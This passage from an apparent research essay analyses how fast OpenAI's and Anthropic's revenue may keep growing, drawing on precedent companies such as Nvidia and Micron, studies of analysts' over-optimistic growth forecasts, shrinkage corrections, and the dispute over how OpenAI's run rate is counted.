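| Micron, fiscal 2026 | Shortage of memory chips | Still rising in late 2026 |

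A price spike or an emergency raises revenue without giving customers a lasting reason to spend more. Cheniere's customers paid more for gas in 2022 because it was scarce, and stopped paying more when the shortage ended. Gilead had a different problem because its drug cures most patients in a few months. Each sale left fewer people to treat, and the sales to people who had waited years for a treatment could happen only once. Google, Uber and Nvidia kept finding new customers or new uses for what they sold, and their revenue kept rising, though Google's and Uber's growth slowed a lot.

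This pattern rests on seven or eight cases, which are easier to sort in hindsight. If AI companies cut their spending on chips next year, Nvidia's record would look a lot like Cheniere's. A better test is to split revenue growth into price and quantity, which can be done before the outcome is known.

Micron's growth in its latest quarter came mostly from higher prices. Revenue from DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rose 27% from the previous quarter. Evertiq reports that prices rose by a high-teens percentage, while the amount of memory shipped rose by only about 5%. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand* that demand from AI companies had caused a worldwide shortage. Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, reached 87%. A year earlier, Micron (2025) forecast a margin of just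 over 50%.

Nvidia's gross margin hardly moved while its revenue doubled, going from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026. Its production costs therefore roughly doubled too, which suggests that it was mostly selling more, or more elaborate, hardware and not just charging more for the same thing. (It could also have passed on higher costs for parts such as memory, so the margin alone does not settle the matter.)

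High prices usually end when producers add capacity. Micron plans to start production at new factories between mid-2027 and 2030, and expects the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a little over 20% in each of 2027 and 2028. Once prices stop rising, the industry's DRAM revenue can grow no faster than that, and it will shrink if prices fall by more than about a sixth in a year.

The downturn may not come for some time. Micron's chief executive said the company could not yet see when supply would catch up with demand, and SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Micron forecasts revenue of $61.5 billion for its next quarter. If revenue stayed at that level for all four quarters of fiscal 2027, the year's total would be 1.85 times that of fiscal 2026.

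Micron has also signed 26 contracts that oblige customers to pay whether or not they take the chips, and it expects these contracts to bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Customers have so far backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. That is less than a quarter of what Micron earned in fiscal 2026, so it would not replace much revenue if the market declined.

### How much weight "no precedent" can bear

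Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI would probably miss its projection, because companies usually don't grow that fast from that size. Epoch had no comprehensive database of company revenue, so it asked three language models (GPT-5 Pro, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) for precedents and checked some of the answers by hand. This method is good at finding famous companies but may well miss others, so the number of precedents it found is a minimum.

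The table omits at least one famous company, the energy trader Enron, which reported revenue of about $13 billion in 1996, $40 billion in 1999 and $101 billion in 2000. That is faster growth than any of the seven US companies in the table had. Most of it came from booking the full value of the energy Enron traded, and the company went bankrupt in an accounting scandal in 2001. Epoch AI may have had good reason to leave Enron out, but the list is incomplete as a record of the revenue companies have reported, if not of what they truly earned.

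The thresholds also matter. Epoch AI counted from the year when a company's revenue was closest to $10 billion, which in practice meant between $9 billion and $13 billion. It found that starting the other companies a year earlier would not change the main result. But measuring the time between two thresholds misses rapid growth that begins between them. Nvidia took eight years by this measure despite its two doublings, and Micron's three-year rise would not show up because its revenue was already well above $10 billion when the rise began.

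Epoch AI focused on recent US companies to keep market access, politics and the supply of capital roughly comparable. That is reasonable for judging OpenAI, but it leaves out most of the world's large companies. In the spring of 2026, Axios ran a broader, informal search that included technology, oil and wartime manufacturing. It found no company in any era that had grown as fast as Anthropic from a similar size without acquisitions. However, it compared Anthropic's run rate with other companies' annual revenue, which favours Anthropic. Axios also claimed that Anthropic had grown almost four times as much in one quarter as Google did in three years. This compares dollars added, a measure that nearly always makes a large company look faster than a small one. Google's revenue grew about 15-fold in those three years, while Anthropic's run rate grew a little over threefold in the quarter.

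Even a complete list of fast growers would not give a base rate, because Epoch AI did not count the companies that reached $10 billion and then grew slowly. The newest cases also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Nvidia, Micron and SK hynix are all growing because of spending on AI data centres, and some of that money comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the labs' revenue fell short of expectations, their suppliers' growth would probably slow.

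The lack of a precedent justifies a low prior (the probability estimated before looking at the particular company), but not a prior of zero, because every record was unprecedented when it was set. How far the estimate should rise from there depends on how unusual the company already is.

Suppose that 20,000 companies have reached $10 billion in revenue, and that 10 of them went on to grow 7.7-fold in three years. The prior chance of such growth is then 0.05%. Now suppose that 5 of those 10 had tripled their revenue in the year before they reached $10 billion, and that 20 of the other 19,990 had too. Of the 25 companies that tripled, 5 went on to grow 7.7-fold, so a company that has just tripled has a 20% chance of doing so. If 200 of the others had tripled instead of 20, the chance would be 2.4%.

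These numbers are invented. The most important figure is how many companies tripled their revenue at this size and then slowed, but Epoch AI's search offers only a few candidates. Moderna is one, but sales of a pandemic vaccine are weak evidence about software. Until there are more cases, a forecaster has to rely on slower-growing companies or on the labs' own short records. You and Bye rely on the labs' records, treating every further quarter of hypergrowth as important evidence about future AI revenue.

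## How analysts misjudge the slowing of growth

Stock analysts, most of whom work for banks and brokerages, publish forecasts for thousands of companies, and researchers have compared decades of these forecasts with the results. Besides estimates for the next year or two, many analysts publish a single figure for how fast a company's earnings (its profits) will grow each year over its next full business cycle, which takes three to five years. The IBES database has collected these long-term growth forecasts since 1981. Researchers usually use the consensus, the average forecast for each company.

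One company's growth is a poor test of whether analysts are biased, because a forecast can be wrong by chance. Researchers therefore rank all companies by analysts' growth forecasts at the end of a year, divide them into groups and follow each group for several years, since most of the chance errors cancel out in a large group. If analysts are unbiased, companies forecast to grow by about 20% a year should grow at about that rate on average, even if few of them come close to it.

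### The size of the errors

Chan and colleagues ran this test on five groups of US companies, using data from 1982 to 1998. The table shows the median forecast in each group and the median growth over the next five years. Growth is per share and excludes reinvested dividends, which their figures given earlier include.

| Group, by forecast | Forecast earnings growth per year | Actual earnings growth | Actual sales growth |
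|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Second | 10.2% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| Middle | 12.3% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Fourth | 15.1% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Highest | 22.4% | 9.5% | 9.9% |

Analysts ranked the groups in roughly the right order but overestimated growth in all of them. The error was largest for the companies they expected to grow fastest, at 13 percentage points a year, compared with 4 for those they expected to grow slowest.

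Most of the error in the highest group came after the first year. Earnings grew 18.3% in that year, not far below the forecast. Sales grew 13.7% in the first year and 11.6% in the second but averaged 9.9% over five years, which implies growth of only about 8% a year in the last three. (This is approximate, because medians do not compound exactly.) Analysts judged the current growth of these companies fairly well but expected it to last much longer than it did.

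*Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) examines a more extreme group, the tenth of US companies with the highest forecasts of earnings growth, ranked each December from 1981 to 2015. The average forecast for this group was about 39% a year, but earnings grew an average of 11% a year over the next five years, compared with 8% at all other companies. The averages for actual growth leave out companies that were losing money at the start or end of the five years, and 31% of the top group were losing money when analysts made the forecasts.

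Investors seem to have made the same mistake. La Porta (1996) found that between 1982 and 1991, shares in the companies with the highest growth forecasts returned 20 percentage points a year less than shares in those with the lowest. Dechow and Sloan's *Returns to contrarian investment strategies* (1997) found a gap of 15 points in a similar sample, and Bordalo, La Porta and colleagues found 12 points over a longer period. If investors had discounted the high forecasts, they would have paid less for the shares and earned more normal returns.

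Forecasts for the whole market are too high as well. McKinsey's *Equity analysts* found that over 25 years analysts expected long-term earnings growth of 10–12% a year at large US companies, when the actual rate was 6%. Growth beat the forecasts only twice, both times in the recovery from a recession. Analysts were slow to revise their figures, so their errors grew when the economy slowed. Chopra (1998), in *Why So Much Error in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts?*, found that 12-month forecasts of earnings growth averaged 17.7%, also more than twice the actual rate, although they seemed to have improved after 1993.

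The Evidence-Based Investor describes a test by Chingono and Obenshain of whether analysts could pick out the 20% of companies whose earnings would grow fastest. Fewer than half of the picks were right, though random picks would be right only 20% of the time. As in the other studies, analysts may be somewhat able to tell which companies will grow faster, but much less able to tell by how much.

### From earnings to revenue

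Nearly all of this evidence is about earnings, but the question about the labs is how fast their revenue will grow. Earnings are more erratic than revenue because they also depend on costs. If a company has steady revenue of $100 million and its costs fall from $99 million to $97 million, its earnings triple from $1 million to $3 million.

Sales growth is easier to predict than earnings growth. Chan and colleagues built a model that used nine facts about each company, including its past sales growth, research spending and the analysts' forecast. It explained about 12% of the variation in sales growth over five years, but only 3% of the variation in earnings growth. Earnings are harder to predict partly because reported profits include one-off gains and losses. Models that exclude these and use analysts' forecasts for each separate year explain about a quarter of the variation in earnings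 growth in more recent data.

Analysts were probably too optimistic about sales as well as earnings. At the median rates in the table, sales in the highest group would have grown 1.6-fold in five years. For earnings to grow 2.7-fold in that time, as analysts forecast, profit margins would have had to rise by about 70%, for example from 10% of sales to 17%. Analysts are unlikely to have expected that of a whole group of companies, so they probably expected sales to grow much faster than they did. The table does not show how much faster, but the error was probably smaller than for earnings.

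A mismatch in definitions may also exaggerate the errors. IBES defines the forecast as growth in a company's operating earnings, but the studies measure growth in earnings per share. If a company's earnings grow 20% while it issues 5% more shares, its earnings per share grow only 14%. Fast-growing companies often issue shares to pay for their growth, so this could explain a few percentage points of the gap in the highest group, but hardly all 13.

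### Why analysts expect growth to last

Bordalo and colleagues argue that analysts give too much weight to recent success. Their theory, diagnostic expectations, builds on a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge an outcome to be likely when it is merely typical of a group. An outcome is typical if it is much more common in the group than elsewhere, even if it is rare in the group.

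Suppose 1% of ordinary companies become the next Google, compared with 5% of companies that have just reported very fast growth. Fast growth makes that outcome five times as likely, so it comes readily to mind. In the theory, people multiply each outcome's true probability by its ratio of this kind raised to a power θ (theta), then scale the results to add up to 100%. At θ = 0, beliefs are accurate. At θ = 0.9, the value Bordalo and colleagues estimated, an analyst would put the fast-growing company's chance of becoming the next Google at 19% instead of 5%.

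The same θ determines how strongly analysts react to news. When a company's earnings beat expectations, part of the surprise is temporary and part will last. A rational analyst raises the estimate of lasting earning power by K times the surprise, whereas an analyst with diagnostic expectations raises it by K × (1 + θ) times the surprise. With the estimated K of about 0.76, a rational analyst would respond to a 10% surprise by raising the estimate 7.6%, while an analyst with diagnostic expectations would raise it 14.4%, which is more than the surprise itself.

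Bordalo and colleagues estimated θ partly from how analysts' forecast revisions predict their errors. When analysts had raised a forecast by 10 percentage points over three years, growth over the next four years fell short of it by about 3 points more than when they had left it unchanged. If analysts used information well, their revisions would not predict their errors.

Analysts may also overestimate growth because optimistic forecasts help their employers earn commissions when clients trade and fees when companies hire them as investment bankers. Hong and Kubik found in 2003 that brokerages reward optimistic analysts who promote stocks, according to *The Accuracy of Analysts Long Term Earnings Per Share Forecasts*. *The Relation Between Analysts' Forecasts of Long-Term Earnings Growth and Stock Price* (Dechow, Hutton and Sloan, 2000) found that when companies sold new shares, the most optimistic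 growth forecasts came from analysts whose employers were leading the sale. In mid-2001, long-term growth forecasts averaged about 18% for US companies and 11% for foreign companies of similar size. Chan and colleagues suggest that the US forecasts may have been higher because analysts there had closer ties to investment bankers.

Regulators later tried to weaken those ties. According to IBJ, a 2003 settlement cost the ten largest Wall Street firms $1.4 billion and aimed to prevent conflicts of interest between their bankers and analysts. McKinsey found that forecasts were still too optimistic afterwards. This is only weak evidence against the incentives explanation, because most of the 25 years McKinsey studied came before the settlement, and analysts still had reasons to encourage trading.

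The link between revisions and errors is better evidence. A steady incentive to please clients would inflate forecasts all the time, but would not by itself make them less accurate after analysts had raised them. Share prices also suggest that the optimism was genuine, at least among investors. Bordalo and colleagues found that shares in the top group tended to rise around earnings announcements in the years before they joined it, and did poorly around announcements afterwards. If investors had known that the forecasts were inflated to please clients, ordinary results would not have disappointed them. But investors may have believed forecasts that the analysts themselves did not. Dechow and Sloan found that share prices seemed to follow analysts' biased forecasts, and found no systematic sign that investors were extrapolating past growth themselves.

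Overreaction does not explain the whole error either. When Bordalo and colleagues simulated their model, the top group was forecast to grow 22.5% on average and grew 9.8%, a gap of about 13 points, compared with 28 points in the real data. They attribute the difference to analysts being too optimistic about companies in general, which fits the incentives explanation. But analysts overestimated the slowest group in the earlier table by only 4 points, so general optimism probably leaves part of the gap unexplained. In *A Test of the Errors-in-Expectations Explanation*, Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis used analysts' forecasts from 1976 to 1997 and found no support for the idea that investors extrapolate past success. However, they compared companies by share price relative to measures such as earnings, which is a less direct test than comparing them by growth forecast.

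The loss of failed companies from the data cannot explain analysts' optimism, because it tends to make their forecasts look less optimistic than they were. In Chan and colleagues' highest group, 38% of the companies that survived the first year had disappeared by the fifth, compared with 23% in the middle group. If many of them had failed, the survivors' growth overstates the whole group's. Chan and colleagues also calculated the earnings of a portfolio that included every company and reinvested the money in the remaining ones whenever one disappeared. In the highest group, the portfolio's earnings grew 11.3% a year, half the forecast.

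McNichols and O'Brien showed in 1997 that analysts with a low opinion of a company often stop covering it instead of publishing a low forecast, which raises the average of the remaining forecasts.

### When forecasts are too low

Growth forecasts that are far too high on average for a group of companies can still be far too low for the fastest-growing ones. Suppose analysts forecast 40% revenue growth for each of 100 companies, then 90 of them grow by 5% and the other ten double. Average growth is 14.5%, so the forecasts are 25.5 points too high on average but 60 points too low for the ten that doubled. Forecasting 14.5% for every company would reduce the average error to zero, but the forecast for each company would still be wrong.

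Actual growth has a similar but less extreme shape. Bordalo and colleagues found that exceptional growers were more common among the companies with the highest forecasts than among other companies, but that analysts greatly overestimated how many there would be. Analysts also missed companies with good prospects whose recent results had been poor.

Investors make a similar mistake when they price shares. Chan and colleagues studied the tenth of companies whose earnings grew fastest over five years, at a median of about 42% a year. At the start of that period, these companies were cheap, with $2.32 of sales for every dollar of share price, compared with $1.49 for the rest. By the end, their figure had fallen to $1.50. Some of them were recovering from unusually low profits, which makes growth look faster, but investors had still failed to foresee the recovery.

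Nvidia is the most important recent case. Its revenue had barely grown the year before, and in May 2023 analysts expected about $30 billion for the current fiscal year. Nvidia's revenue that year was $60.9 billion. The table shows one quarter from each of three fiscal years, with analysts' consensus just before Nvidia issued its own forecast.

| Quarter to | Fiscal year | Consensus | Actual revenue | Actual above consensus by |
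|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 2024 | $7.2 billion | $13.5 billion | 89% |
| April 2024 | 2025 | $22.2 billion | $26.0 billion | 17% |
| April 2025 | 2026 | $41.8 billion | $44.1 billion | 5% |

The first error is extraordinary for a forecast of a quarter that had already begun. Analysts then caught up, and two years later they were almost right. Bordalo and colleagues found some evidence that analysts react too little to news when forecasting one or two years ahead, whereas they overreact when forecasting three to five years ahead. The researchers suggest that analysts overreact in their beliefs but are slow to change their published figures. A forecaster can therefore underestimate how quickly a company is taking off and, once the growth is obvious, overestimate how long it will last. With Nvidia, analysts have so far made only the first of these two mistakes. These three quarters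 are weak evidence of how often analysts make it, because they come from a single company that stands out because it beat expectations.

A base rate can mislead in the same direction, as it did for Amazon. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, compared 43 analysts' forecasts of Amazon's 2019 sales growth with the past growth of companies whose profit margins had changed similarly. The forecasts ranged from 14% to 23%. Only about 12% of the comparison companies had grown as fast as the highest forecast, so Theising and colleagues concluded that analysts should have good reasons for such optimism. Amazon's sales grew by about 20% that year, in the upper half of the analysts' range.

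### Correcting a forecast

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to correct forecasts for overconfidence. As Theising and colleagues describe it, the forecaster estimates how well such forecasts predict outcomes and moves the forecast towards the average of the reference class, moving it further when they predict poorly. This is the shrinkage formula from earlier, with a forecast in place of a past result.

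Take a company with $4 billion in sales that analysts expect to grow by 40% a year for five years. In Mauboussin and Callahan's data, US companies with sales of $2–5 billion grew by an average of 6.9% a year over five years. The shrinkage factor is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is the square root of the share of variation that the forecasts explain. Chan and colleagues' model explained 11.75% of the variation in five-year sales growth, which gives a correlation of 0.34. The corrected forecast is

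6.9% + 0.34 × (40% − 6.9%) = 18.2% a year.

After five years, the company's sales would be about $9 billion instead of $21.5 billion. Even $9 billion may be too high, because the correlation comes from a model with nine predictors, and the analysts' forecast alone would probably be less accurate.

Earnings offer a rough check. The correlation for earnings in the same model is only 0.18, and Bordalo and colleagues found average growth of 8% outside the top group. Using those two figures, a forecast of 40% shrinks to about 14%. Earnings at companies with forecasts of around 39% actually grew by 11%, so the correction removes most of the error.

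The correction gives the average outcome for many companies with the same forecast, so it is far too low for the few that keep growing fast. Five-year growth in Mauboussin and Callahan's group of companies has a standard deviation of 11.1 points, and a correlation of 0.34 reduces that only to 10.4. Growth of 40% is then about two standard deviations above the corrected forecast, so about one such company in fifty would reach it if growth followed a bell curve. Anyone deciding how much computing capacity to order needs that range as well as the average.

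Shrinking forecasts towards the class average also misleads when analysts know more than usual. If customers have signed firm orders for most of the expected sales, a correlation of 0.7 might be more realistic, and the corrected forecast would be 30%. The class average can also be out of date. When a new technology speeds up growth across an industry, shrinking every forecast towards past growth will make them all too low.

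For companies that grow as fast as the labs, the adjusted forecast depends on whether the forecaster works in percentages or log growth. If the original forecast is that revenue will triple in a year, the same average and correlation give growth of 73% using percentages but 52% using log growth. There are too few past cases to show which is more accurate.

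## OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and how forecasts of it have fared

Anthropic's revenue has been public since October 2026, when the company published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. OpenAI is still private, and its quarterly figures come from what it tells investors. The table lists recognised revenue separately from run rates.

| Period | Anthropic, recognised | OpenAI, recognised | Anthropic, run rate | OpenAI, run rate |
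|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | over $1 billion | | |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $3.7 billion | $1 billion (year end) | |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion | $9 billion (year end) | $20 billion (year end) |
| Third quarter 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.4 billion | | |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $2.0 billion | | | |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | | $14 billion (February) | |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | $47 billion (May) | |
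| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | $71 billion (30 September) | $50 billion (30 September) |
| October 2026 | | | $81 billion (31 October) | |

IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gives Anthropic's yearly revenue, and Rijo gives the latest quarterly figures. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, including $1.16 billion in the first half, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026), and $1.38 billion in the third quarter. Subtracting those two amounts from the yearly total leaves about $2.0 billion for the fourth quarter.

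OpenAI's numbers are less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person, who said third-quarter revenue was up nearly 50% from the previous quarter and nearly threefold from a year earlier. The table's figures for those two earlier quarters are calculated from these growth rates.

Anthropic's run rates for February and May come from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and Ehsan calculated the one for 30 September. Willison (2026) quoted a press account of Anthropic's formula in May. That formula matches the one in the prospectus, so the later run rates should be comparable with each other.

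### How much Anthropic has slowed

Anthropic's annual revenue growth has hardly slowed. Its revenue grew 9.4× in 2024 and 11.9× in 2025. If its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50 billion, 11 times the 2025 total.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. Revenue would grow about 36-fold in a year at the first rate and 4.6-fold at the second, and even the second is far above the threshold for hypergrowth.

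Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollar terms. Its quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third, so its percentage growth did not fall only because the company had become larger.

The quarters before that make the slowdown look less like the start of a steady decline. Growth was about 48% in the last quarter of 2025 and 132% in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic therefore had two quarters of unusually fast growth and then returned to its late-2025 pace, from a base more than eight times as large. Someone who saw only the last two growth rates, between which log growth fell by 57% in three months, might conclude that growth was about to vanish.

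October's figures are inconclusive. The run rate rose 14% that month, about the same monthly pace as in the third quarter. But the run rate on 30 September was only about 5% higher than the quarter's revenue multiplied by four. That gap represents roughly one month of growth, so Anthropic was probably growing slowly towards the end of the quarter, and part of October's rise may be a rebound. From the middle of August (the midpoint of the quarter) to the middle of October, growth averaged about 9% a month. A year at that rate would multiply revenue by 2.9, compared with 4.8 at October's rate. The two-month estimate is rough because it mixes recognised revenue with a run rate, but it is a better guide than October alone because it covers a longer period.

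### What customers pay for

OpenAI built its business on ChatGPT, whose users can pay a monthly subscription. Subscription revenue grows mainly by adding subscribers, because someone who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year however much they use the product. A company needs more than 50 million such subscribers to earn $13 billion a year.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by the token spend more when they use the models more. Coding agents use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question because they read files, write code, run it and correct their own mistakes, often for hours. Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, was largely responsible for the company's growth in 2026, according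 to CNBC, as cited in Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

Two figures in the prospectus help to separate growth from new customers and growth from heavier use. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers that had paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. About 250 of them had paid at least $10 million. Rijo also reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were now paying about nine times as much in total, counting any that had left as zero.

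Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 12.3-fold over the same year. If the retention figure covers the same periods, customers from a year ago account for nearly three quarters of current revenue (9 ÷ 12.3). Many of the new large customers must then have already been customers a year ago, but spent less. A firm that spent $12,000 on a trial in 2025 and increased its spending ninefold, the average rate, would now pay $108,000 and count as large.

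Usage-linked revenue can grow very fast, because a company doesn't have to find its satisfied customers again and they can give agents more work at any time. This growth is also easier to reverse than growth in subscriptions or long contracts, and Ehsan points out that such revenue can fall as quickly as it rose. But Anthropic has many more large customers than it did a year ago, so it depends less on any one of them.

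OpenAI's revenue growth has also picked up after a period of slower growth. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits newer models and products for businesses. The Straits Times also credits agents and aggressive price cuts.

Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, the same usage would have brought in about $17.6 billion, and growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. Price cuts therefore explain little of the fall in growth from 144%, but almost half of the fall in revenue added each quarter, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

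Customers might have used the models less at the old prices, so the cuts probably cost less than $600 million. OpenAI's growth sped up while it was cutting prices, which suggests that cheaper models can increase total revenue. But some of the extra customers may have come from Anthropic, and customers who switch labs don't add to the industry's revenue.

### Adding the two labs together

When a company moves $1 million a month of coding work from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI's revenue falls and Anthropic's rises, but total spending on AI stays the same. The two labs' combined revenue is therefore a better measure of how fast demand is growing than either lab's revenue alone.

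OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue was about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $108 billion. That was about 48% more than in the second quarter and about 5.6 times as much as a year earlier.

The two labs' combined revenue growth also slowed less than Anthropic's. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was probably between $5 billion and $6.7 billion, which would mean that combined growth was between 60% and 88% in the second quarter, before falling to 48% in the third. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% to 47% over the same period. Customers switching between the labs may explain some of Anthropic's spring surge and some of OpenAI's recovery, but the totals don't show how many switched. Each lab's growth could also have slowed and sped up for other reasons, such as when it released new models.

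Switching between the two labs doesn't fully cancel out in their combined revenue, because they book cloud sales differently. If a customer moves $100 of spending from OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud to Anthropic's on Amazon's, OpenAI's revenue falls by $20 and Anthropic's rises by $100. Combined revenue rises by $80, even though the customer spends the same amount. A switch in the other direction lowers it by $80. Combined revenue also includes sales to customers the two labs have won from Google and other rivals.

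### The dispute over OpenAI's run rate

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. In October, the Financial Times reported that documents shared with OpenAI's backers put it at close to $50 billion at the end of September. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, which relayed the Financial Times report, described the lower figure as $20 billion less than OpenAI had led investors to believe.

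The $50 billion figure follows OpenAI's usual accounting, which includes only its own share of certain sales through partners. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) says that OpenAI reached $70 billion by adding the partners' share, because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. The higher figure therefore includes money that customers pay but OpenAI never receives.

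Suppose that all the partner sales in question go through Azure and that OpenAI counts 20% of each. The $20 billion gap between the $50 billion and $70 billion figures is then the 80% that OpenAI doesn't count, so Azure customers spend $25 billion a year on its models and OpenAI counts $5 billion of that. The remaining $45 billion of the $50 billion comes from sales that it counts in full. On these assumptions, more than a third of what customers spend on OpenAI's models ($25 billion of $70 billion) goes through Microsoft.

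The size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on how revenue is counted. If we count everything customers pay, OpenAI had $70 billion and Anthropic $71 billion on the same date. If we count only what the labs keep, OpenAI had $50 billion and Anthropic roughly $64–67 billion, assuming cloud partners keep the 6–10% of Anthropic's revenue that Axios' source estimated. The lead is larger under the second method because Microsoft keeps most of the revenue from an Azure sale, while Anthropic's partners seem to keep much less.

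The $70 billion figure better reflects how much the world spends on OpenAI's models, but the $50 billion figure is more useful for judging whether OpenAI can pay for its compute commitments, because the company cannot spend Microsoft's share.

Mixing the two would badly distort estimates of growth. OpenAI said that its run rate passed $20 billion in 2025. If OpenAI calculated that figure by its usual method, its run rate grew 2.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of 3.4× a year. Comparing the $20 billion with the $70 billion in the September reports would instead give 5.3× a year.

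Even the lower figure is 25% above OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue of $40 billion. Growth of 50% a quarter would explain a gap of only about 14%. OpenAI may therefore have been growing unusually fast in September, while Anthropic seems to have slowed, although "close to $50 billion" may be a rounded figure.

### How past forecasts have done

The public usually learns of the labs' own projections through leaks. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2029. OpenAI's actual revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, and by then it expected to reach $100 billion in 2028.

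Anthropic underestimated its revenue by more than OpenAI did. In early 2025 it told investors to expect $2.2 billion that year, or $3.7 billion in an optimistic case, and its revenue was $4.6 billion. Its optimistic case for 2027 was $34.5 billion. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it will have passed its 2027 figure more than a year early. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion by the end of 2026, or $26 billion at best. The run rate reached $47 billion by May 2026. Anthropic's forecast for the second quarter of 2026 was closer. Augment reports that it projected $10.9 billion, about 6% less than its actual revenue.

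Outsiders made similar errors. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI progress, asked people who follow the field to predict the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of the year. The median forecast was about $16 billion, and the actual figure was about $30 billion. The same people predicted AI models' test scores much more accurately, so they mostly misjudged how much customers would pay for the models.

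Epoch AI fitted trend lines to each lab's revenue from the point when it first reached a run rate of $1 billion. In early 2026 it put the growth at 10× a year for Anthropic and 3.4× for OpenAI. If those lines are extended from the run rates at the end of 2025, OpenAI's grows from $20 billion to $50 billion by the end of September 2026, which matches the actual figure. Anthropic's grows from $9 billion to $61 billion by the end of October, a quarter below the actual figure.

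| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for its 2025 revenue | $11.6 billion | $13.1 billion | 1.13 |
| Anthropic, for its 2025 revenue (base case) | $2.2 billion | $4.6 billion | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, for its 2025 revenue (optimistic case) | $3.7 billion | $4.6 billion | 1.24 |
| AI Digest's respondents, for three labs' run rate at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30 billion | 1.9 |
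| Anthropic, for its run rate at the end of 2026 (best case) | $26 billion | $81 billion by October | 3.1 so far |
| Anthropic, for the second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 1.06 |
| Epoch AI's trend, for OpenAI in September 2026 | $50 billion | $50 billion | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI's trend, for Anthropic in October 2026 | $61 billion | $81 billion | 1.3 |

None of these forecasts was too high, which is surprising for the labs' own forecasts, since a company raising money has good reason to overpromise. The trend lines were more accurate than most of the judgement-based forecasts, even though 10× a year must have seemed an implausible rate to extrapolate. But they had the advantage of starting later, and Epoch AI did not present them as a prediction that such growth would last.

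Extrapolating from a single quarter produced forecasts that were far too high. The table below shows what a forecaster would have predicted for Anthropic by assuming that each quarter's growth would match the previous quarter's.

| Quarter of 2026 | Predicted revenue | Actual revenue | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.0 billion | $4.7 billion | 36% too low |
| Second | $11.0 billion | $11.6 billion | 5% too low |
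| Third | $28.2 billion | $17.0 billion | 66% too high |

This crude rule was slightly more accurate than Anthropic's own forecast for the second quarter, but it failed both when growth took off and when it dropped back. A forecaster who trusted it in July would have overestimated Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $11 billion, a large error for anyone committing money to data centres on that basis.

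The forecasts that were too low are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Several missed for the same reason: businesses adopted coding agents faster than almost anyone expected. The sample is also biased, because people study OpenAI's and Anthropic's old projections as a result of the two companies' success, while start-ups that promised investors billions and earned little get less attention.

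All of the forecasts in the first table also covered less than two years, whereas stock analysts make their largest errors over three to five years. The labs' forecast record so far resembles the early part of Nvidia's, when analysts underestimated how sharply revenue would rise. No long-range projection from 2024 or 2025 has reached its target date yet.

OpenAI's projection of $100 billion for 2028 is the most important of those. It required revenue to grow 1.97× a year, which implies about $26 billion in 2026. OpenAI is ahead of that schedule. Its revenue in the second and third quarters totaled about $16.7 billion, so if the fourth quarter equals the third, it will pass $26 billion even without counting the first quarter.

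OpenAI now needs much slower growth to reach the target. Its run rate was $50 billion in September 2026 and would have to double by the middle of 2028, about 21 months later, which requires growth of about 1.5× a year. If it grew at 1.3× a year, the median rate at which Epoch AI's seven US companies went from $10 billion to $100 billion, its 2028 revenue would be about $80 billion, short of the target.

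By May, OpenAI had raised its revenue forecast, to $284 billion for 2030. Reaching that would require growth of about 1.6× a year for almost four years from September's run rate.

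## Whether past companies are a fair guide to AI labs

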